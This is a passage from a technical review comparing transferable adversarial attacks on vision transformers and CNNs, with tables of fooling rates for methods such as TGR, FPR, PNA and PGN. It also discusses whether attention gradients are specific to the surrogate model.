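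| Attack on ViT | Study | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | PiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Liu and colleagues | 39.4 | 58.4 | 42.2 | 40.4 | 55.0 |
| PGN | Liu and colleagues | 68.9 | 75.7 | 72.4 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| PNA with PatchOut | Wang and colleagues | 47.3 | 69.3 | 53.9 | 55.8 | 64.2 |
| Self-ensemble with refinement | Wang and colleagues | 48.9 | 82.7 | 63.8 | 41.5 | 66.6 |
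| FPR | Wang and colleagues | 56.6 | 83.6 | 70.9 | 54.6 | 71.0 |
| TGR | Wang and colleagues | 57.9 | 80.3 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| Redundancy method | Wang and colleagues | 76.8 | 90.1 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 92.7 |

In the study by Liu and colleagues, TGR fools ResNet-50 53.4% of the time and FPR 52.3%, both more than 4 points below their benchmark results, while the redundancy method's 77.7% is about a point above its benchmark result. Over a baseline of 39.4%, the benchmark results on ResNet-50 are gains of roughly 8 points for PNA with PatchOut, 18 for TGR and 37 for the redundancy method. The baseline is uncertain by about 5 points, so the gain from PNA with PatchOut could be as small as 3 points if the benchmark's own baseline is higher.

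The self-ensemble row isn't strictly comparable, because that attack uses a surrogate with its own trained modules. It fools the benchmark's ViT only 66.3% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other attacks in the benchmark rows, so its surrogate is probably a different network.

FPR outperformed TGR in its own paper, fooling PiT 73.0% of the time and Swin 88.5%, compared with 63.8% and 81.1% for TGR. In the benchmark, FPR's rates on both networks are about 18 points lower than in its paper and fall below TGR's. Liu and colleagues also measured lower rates for FPR than for TGR on both. The FPR settings may be tuned closely to one set of weights, or the implementations may differ.

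PGN, the most important comparison, was much stronger than TGR in the study by Liu and colleagues against every target except VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, where it led by 3 to 4 points. The redundancy method beat PGN by an average of 9 points with ViT as the surrogate and 12 with PiT, but by only 3.6 with Swin. An attack can therefore get much of the improvement over MI-FGSM without using the transformer's structure. PGN needs more computation, however, because it evaluates several gradients at each step.

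### Whether attention gradients are specific to the surrogate

PNA provides the cleanest evidence that attention gradients are specific to the surrogate, because it adds no randomness or computation. In tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, removing the attention gradient raised average transfer to other transformers with all four surrogates, by 9 points for CaiT-S (a deeper transformer), 12 for Visformer-S, 13 for ViT-B/16 and 27 for PiT-B. If transformers shared the weaknesses that attention gradients expose, removing those gradients should have lowered transfer between them.

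The benchmark's results for ATA, which works directly on the surrogate's attention and token embeddings, are consistent with this. ATA fools PiT 13.3% of the time and Swin 8.4%, far less often than MI-FGSM does. It fools VGG-16 87.0% of the time, so its low rates on these transformers don't reflect a general failure to transfer.

PNA's gains don't prove that attention is special, because SGM and LinBP also improve transfer by weakening or changing part of a CNN's gradient. Weakening any gradient path that depends on fine details of the surrogate could have the same effect. The QKV results above suggest that the attention weights aren't the only part of a transformer whose gradient hurts transfer. A better test would remove the gradient through the values, or a random share of the gradient as large as the share PNA removes, and check whether transfer rises as much as it does with PNA.

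When the FPR researchers restricted each method to the same five blocks of ViT-B, cutting the attention gradient raised average transfer from 50.9% to 60.6%, and AMD raised it to 80.3%. If cutting the gradient accounts for about 10 points of AMD's gain, the other 20 or so probably come from its random attention maps, which make each step attack a slightly different network, as masking does in Mixer layers. The researchers also conclude that a smaller attention gradient helps transfer but doesn't determine it.

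The redundancy method offers another reading, since moderately swapping heads improves transfer. This suggests that the surrogate's heads do overlapping work, so the exact attention map in any one head may matter little to the prediction, even though the gradient depends on it in detail. Attention gradients would then be unreliable guides to other networks even if attention itself is not unique to each network.

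Work with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input image and so smooth out local irregularities, also casts doubt on a strict separation between CNN and transformer surrogates. *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2023) used them in an attack called MIG on the transformer DeiT-S. The resulting adversarial images had similar integrated gradients on DeiT-S and ViT-B, and misdirected both models towards irrelevant regions. MIG transferred better than attacks designed for ViTs at a small perturbation budget. Its advantage isn't limited to transformer surrogates, since in the benchmark it also raises transfer from 57.9% to 69.0% when ResNet-50 is the surrogate and VGG-16 the target.

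Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, attack ViTs by strengthening perturbations of information shared by surrogates trained on the same task and suppressing those tied to one model. The attack doesn't require the model-specific features to lie in the attention weights.

### What the gains on CNNs show

When Wei and colleagues cut the attention gradient, transfer to CNNs rose from 10.63% to 18.75%, a larger proportional gain than on transformers. They took their gains on CNNs as a sign that transformers and CNNs may be less different than people suspect. CNNs have no attention weights of this kind, so the remaining gradient must contain some direction that works on both families.

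That direction need not belong to features that a transformer's structure makes especially clear. VMI and the reward for a larger change both raise transfer to CNNs without using that structure. Comparing surrogates can help separate general gains from those that depend on architecture. The table gives average transfer to four CNNs, in percent, from the tests by Zhang, Huang and colleagues.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | VMI | TGR |
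|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Visformer-S | 40.8 | 52.1 | 62.2 |
| PiT-B | 32.0 | 44.2 | 68.0 |

TGR beats VMI by less than 2 points for ViT-B/16 and CaiT-S, which keep the same token grid throughout. The gap is 10 points for Visformer-S and 24 for PiT-B, which shrink their grids as CNNs do. This pattern would make sense if such hierarchical transformers share more features with CNNs and TGR removes gradients that hide those features.

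Liu and colleagues did not find the large gap for PiT-B. In their tests, TGR's average lead over VMI on four CNNs was 7.8 points with PiT-B as the surrogate and 6.0 with ViT-B/16. The studies share only one of the four CNNs, Inception-v3, but TGR from PiT-B scored 72.1% on it in one study and 57.6% in the other. The link between a surrogate's layout and its gain on CNNs therefore needs to be replicated with the same weights and code.

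Adversarially trained CNNs are a useful check because they rely less on fragile features. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR raised transfer success on three such networks from 19.5% to 29.3%, so at least some of its gain carries over to them. VMI reached 29.0%, however, which again suggests that the benefit comes from a steadier gradient rather than from anything specific to tokens.

The best evidence that the perturbations affect features beyond one classifier's label comes from other tasks. Naseer and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on DeiT-B with an ordinary classification loss and tested them on DETR, a transformer-based object detector. DETR's average precision, which measures how accurately it finds and labels objects, fell from 38.5 without an attack to 19.9 under DIM and 11.1 when DIM used the self-ensemble with refined tokens. They also tested DINO, a self-supervised transformer,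 on outlining objects. Its score was 42.7 without an attack, and the refinement lowered it only from 32.0 to 31.0. The stronger attack therefore damaged features that the detector also needs, but it brought no similar gain on the outlining task.
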